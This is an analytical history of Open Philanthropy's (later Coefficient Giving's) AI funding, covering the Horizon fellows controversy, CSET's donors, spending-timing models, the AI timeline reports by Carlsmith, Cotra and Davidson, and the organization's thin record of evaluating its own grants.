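Even proof that the grant influenced export controls would not show whether it did good, because the controls could be helpful or harmful overall. They may keep dangerous capabilities from a rival's army, but they may also intensify the arms race that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid.

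### Politico's charge of undue influence

The Politico article, published in October 2023, was mainly about Open Philanthropy and described a network steering Washington towards AI's long-term dangers and away from present ones. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had "effectively created" the year before. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The first group cost $2,869,940, by Open Philanthropy's own figures. The three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that year and supplied almost all of CSET's money.

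Some critics objected to the network's priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing, which several people in the network supported, would entrench the leading AI companies.

Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

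Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the grant to OpenAI had bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that strict rules would cost the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, both said their organizations didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document that Politico had found, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. CSET's spokeswoman said the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms.

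The least convincing part of the charge is that anyone was motivated by money, since Moskovitz was giving away so much of his wealth. Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert, because Politico had found much of it on Open Philanthropy's and Horizon's own websites. But a senator's colleagues could easily not know who paid the fellow in the next office, so the former congressman David Skaggs was right to ask for full disclosure.

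The concern about concentrated funding is harder to dismiss. If one donor pays for the think tank that writes a report, the expert who testifies about it and the aide who briefs the senator, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Open Philanthropy had particular reason to care, because it was unsure which policies would help and needed advisers who could tell it when it was wrong. Levine's best answer was that Open Philanthropy also funded many groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

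Criticism continued after 2023. The Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon again in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, noting that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support chip export controls.

### CSET in 2026

Toner succeeded Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still called her interim director in April 2026, although Georgetown University's undated profile, *Helen Toner*, omits "interim". Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, took over just as the funding agreed in 2021 was due to run out.

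CSET did not list Open Philanthropy among its donors for 2025. This doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy's support has ended, because it may have paid its most recent grant earlier. CSET still names it as the only donor ever to have given more than $10 million. The 2025 gifts came to at least $2.4 million, counting each donor at the minimum for its band, but the total could be much higher because the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025.

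The two donors in that band were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Apple and Nvidia each gave less. Nvidia sells the chips whose export to China CSET studies, but its gift was under $15,000, too small to give it much influence. If companies replace Open Philanthropy as the main funders, the question about CSET's independence will become the more common one of whether corporate donors influence its work.

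CSET remained active in the second half of 2026. According to CSET, its researcher Sam Bresnick wrote in Barron's in August about the Trump administration's promotion of AI and chip exports. In September it was looking for someone to lead its research on AI in national security. Its four priorities for the year include the responsible military and intelligence use of AI and the governance of the most advanced systems, which are both close to the dangers Open Philanthropy had in mind in 2019. The other two are the US and Chinese technology industries and a tool for tracking scientific research.

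## The plans for 2019 and how they turned out

The CSET grant was unusually bold for Open Philanthropy at the time. For 2019 as a whole, Karnofsky planned to avoid major growth in giving while the staff investigated the debatable beliefs behind their choice of causes and checked what past grants had achieved.

### The case for saving and the case against

Open Philanthropy was saving money for long-termist work. Karnofsky recalled a year later that it had thought this work "reasonably likely" to deserve more than half of the money eventually. He thought annual giving might not rise much for several more years. Money spent on hen welfare or prison reform in 2019 would not be available if AI work later turned out to be a better use of it.

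Waiting makes sense if the best opportunities will still exist later, but many won't if transformative AI comes soon. Researchers take years to train, and money won't help once the important decisions about AI have been made. This was awkward for Open Philanthropy, because the chance that such AI would arrive by 2036 was one of its reasons for working on the subject.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned this objection into a mathematical model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In the model, a single funder divides its capital each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn interest. Research and influence make the world better prepared. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then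 steeply, then slowly again. Leaving aside a discount for other catastrophes, the funder picks the spending schedule that maximizes

∫ p(t) × s(t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and s(t) is the chance of success given how prepared the world is by then.

How much the funder should spend each year depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult and there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, the funder should spend about 30 per cent of its capital every year this decade. The figure falls to about 12 per cent if that chance is reached only by 2040, and to about 10 per cent if it is reached by 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders worried about AI risk were spending at most 3 per cent a year, and tentatively concluded that they should spend at least 5 per cent.

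They had guessed most of the inputs, and they warned that the model handled research by outsiders poorly. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a different model, in which the best spending rate never exceeded 5 per cent a year, even with AGI expected soon. So the models support spending faster than funders did in 2022, but the case for spending ten times as fast rests on one set of guesses. A funder also needs good projects to spend well, and Open Philanthropy worried that bad ones would do harm.

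Open Philanthropy conceded part of the objection in 2025. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger, who had by then succeeded Karnofsky as chief executive, wrote that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, that this was too slow, and that "we're now playing catchup" (Berger, 2025). He attributed the delay to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and to disappointing results from earlier technical grants. He thought the staff had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

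That regret applies more to the early 2020s than to 2019, when researchers had no models as capable to experiment on. An extra $50 million in 2019 might have bought rather little. Hiring more people to give the money away would have cost far less and probably helped more. Berger (2024) reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grants to reduce global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. Grantmakers were still scarce in 2026, when *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for applicants to Coefficient Giving, said that for every grantmaker the organization fails to hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

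### From $200 million to $2 billion

Open Philanthropy kept to its plan for about two years and then abandoned it.

| Year | Total giving | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over $200 million | – |
| 2020 | over $200 million | – |
| 2021 | over $400 million | – |
| 2022 | over $650 million | – |
| 2023 | over $750 million | – |
| 2024 | about $670 million (implied) | $168 million |
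| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million |
| 2026 (on track for) | $2 billion | over $1 billion |

The 2024 total is inferred from the amount given by donors other than Good Ventures. They gave a little over $100 million that year, which Berger put at about 15 per cent of the total. The AI column may omit some policy grants.

AI had little to do with the first jump. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that GiveWell's recommended charities received $100 million in 2020 and $300 million in 2021. All other giving therefore stayed at roughly $100 million. They then aimed to double total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025. But a fall in the stock market, and especially in the shares of Facebook's parent company, cut Open Philanthropy's available assets by about half during 2022, and Berger dropped the targets in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Up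 to that point, about 70 per cent of all the money had gone to global health and wellbeing, a category that includes farm animals, and 30 per cent to long-termist work.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, and its charitable Future Fund ended with it. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without it, good projects were short of money, and Open Philanthropy's own grants could achieve more. Berger announced in 2024 that he aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. But he kept the higher standard Open Philanthropy had set for such grants after the collapse, because he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years.

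Much of that caution has since gone. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Berger still thought that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Six months later it was on course to nearly triple. In August alone the AI teams committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 and almost five times the value of all the 2018 AI grants, including CSET. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, to fund an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

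The reasoning has also reversed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy saved money because it expected to know more later. Coefficient Giving now argues that money is worth more to organizations today than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It also expects many new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use those donors' money. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that many of these donors would be people enriched by the planned stock-market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

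Donors were also the reason Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In 2019, finding outside donors was a low priority, and its one new partnership with an outside donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, was to begin at around $5 million a year. By 2025, outside donors were giving more than $200 million a year through the organization. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the change on 18 November, and the organization turned its programmes into funds that anyone with enough money could join. It chose the name because a coefficient multiplies the number beside it, and it hopes to multiply the effect of its donors' money.

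### Worldview investigations

Karnofsky wanted new research analysts to identify disputed beliefs that had a large effect on where the money went, study the arguments on both sides, and set them out so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief in "a nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036. The date comes from 2016, when he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of such AI within 20 years. Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the FHI grant, led the work. By 2020 Karnofsky hoped for fairly thorough write-ups on one or two beliefs, though not necessarily publishable ones.

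A year later he reported that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned several academic fields without fitting within any one of them. An analyst had to learn several large literatures without becoming an expert in any, and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved real study. The team had begun with a number of questions about AI risk but ended up working only on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. It had three unfinished drafts and one new researcher, Tom Davidson.

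The three reports came out. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed them as Joseph Carlsmith's on the computing power of the brain, Ajeya Cotra's draft on AI timelines and Davidson's on "semi-informative priors".

Carlsmith asked how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. He compared several ways of estimating this. One was to count the signals that pass between neurons and work out the computation needed to imitate them. Another was to compare parts of the brain, such as the retina, with programs that do similar work. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. A single leading AI chip can now do about that many.

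Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She estimated the computation required from several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation one human brain performs as a person grows up to the computation all animals' brains performed over evolution. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and developers' budgets would grow. Her median estimate was about 2050, and she put the probability of it happening by 2036 at around 15 per cent.

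Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be. He treated the search for AGI as a series of attempts that began in 1956, when the field was founded, and had all failed so far. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in (300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years was

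16 ÷ (300 + 65 + 15) ≈ 4 per cent.

Research and computing have both grown so fast that counting attempts by the amount of either, instead of by years, gives higher figures. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 8 per cent.

The staff's figures for 2036 were close to Karnofsky's initial figure. This agreement offers little reassurance, because Open Philanthropy was checking its own founder's belief. But the reports included their assumptions and calculations, so a critic could change an assumption and see how the result changed. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy also announced an AI Worldviews Contest, which invited outsiders to write essays on AI timelines and risk.

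In the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. The commenter gave no names, so the story is hard to check. If it is accurate, the published 2036 figure was more cautious than what some of the advisers were considering in private.

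### The 2036 forecasts in late 2026

Halfway through Karnofsky's 20 years, "at least 10 per cent" looks too low to be much use as a forecast. Cotra was the first to revise her estimate. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, she brought her median forward to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to 35 per cent. Berger had long been more sceptical than his colleagues, but he wrote in his 2026 letter that people with short timelines had predicted the past year much better than he had. He included a chart from METR, a research group that measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time. That length had risen from seconds in 2020 to many hours by early 2026, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. By September, Coefficient Giving was writing that many experts had brought their forecasts forward, potentially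 to the next few years.

Carlsmith's report has held up best, since he wrote about hardware and said little about dates. Cotra's method was sound enough for her to work out which way to move her forecast when AI improved, but its first median now looks decades too late to many forecasters. Davidson's 8 per cent is harder to fault, because he meant it as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at the state of AI, though anyone who used it as a final answer would have been badly wrong.

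Narrowing the work to timelines also had a drawback, because even certainty that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 wouldn't show that grants could make it safer. In 2021, Carlsmith addressed one of the omitted questions in a draft report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of that by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10 per cent. Davidson examined whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster.

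The people most involved have since left. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards that might stop developers from releasing dangerous systems. He returned as director of AI strategy rather than chief executive, then left in April 2024 for the think tank Carnegie California. Since 2018, he, Berger and the funders had been discussing how Open Philanthropy would run without him. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson left in 2025. Berger was glad that other organizations now did the kind of research they had done, but he missed having people who could turn it into a plan for grants, and said he might rebuild the team.

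### Impact evaluation

For impact evaluation, Karnofsky planned to have someone other than the grantmakers check the grantmakers' reviews of their own results. Morgan Davis, who had moved from operations, led the work. Karnofsky hoped to have "a much better read" on at least one or two groups of grants by 2020.

By the next review, the staff had finished one major case study and were writing several smaller ones. Karnofsky said they could not publish them, often because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. That is a fair reason to keep the documents private, but the staff could still have published their conclusions. A more serious weakness was that they chose grants whose impact they already thought was plausibly significant. Such studies can explain how a hit came about, but a hits-based funder also needs to know how many of its other grants achieved nothing or did harm.

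Open Philanthropy still had no repeatable process, and its goal for 2020 was only to be ready to advertise for more evaluators. It then "temporarily deprioritized" the work, partly because of staff changes and partly because it preferred to look for new causes. Karnofsky expected little progress in 2021, and he and Berger did not mention the project in their review of that year.

Open Philanthropy did some evaluation under other names. In 2021 the staff reviewed their grants for housing reform, judged the returns well above their usual standard, and commissioned an outsider to check the analysis. Javier Prieto published an assessment of the staff's internal forecasts, which can show how well grantmakers predict events but not whether the events did any good. The closest thing to an evaluation of AI grants was a survey in which Eli Rose and Claire Zabel asked hundreds of people working, or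 interested in working, on long-termist causes what had helped them get involved. The survey covered more than AI, and people sometimes misjudge what changed their careers.

Berger's 2026 letter cites as a success a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first class had five fellows, and it now runs several classes a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. As with the AI Fellows, it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway, since MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Coefficient Giving says that for aims such as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons than on formal estimates for each grant.

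Better evaluation might have changed how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI. Berger gave two reasons for the slow spending he came to regret, and one was disappointment with earlier technical grants. If Open Philanthropy had published the evidence for that disappointment in 2022 or 2023, safety researchers could have told it that their work was becoming more productive.
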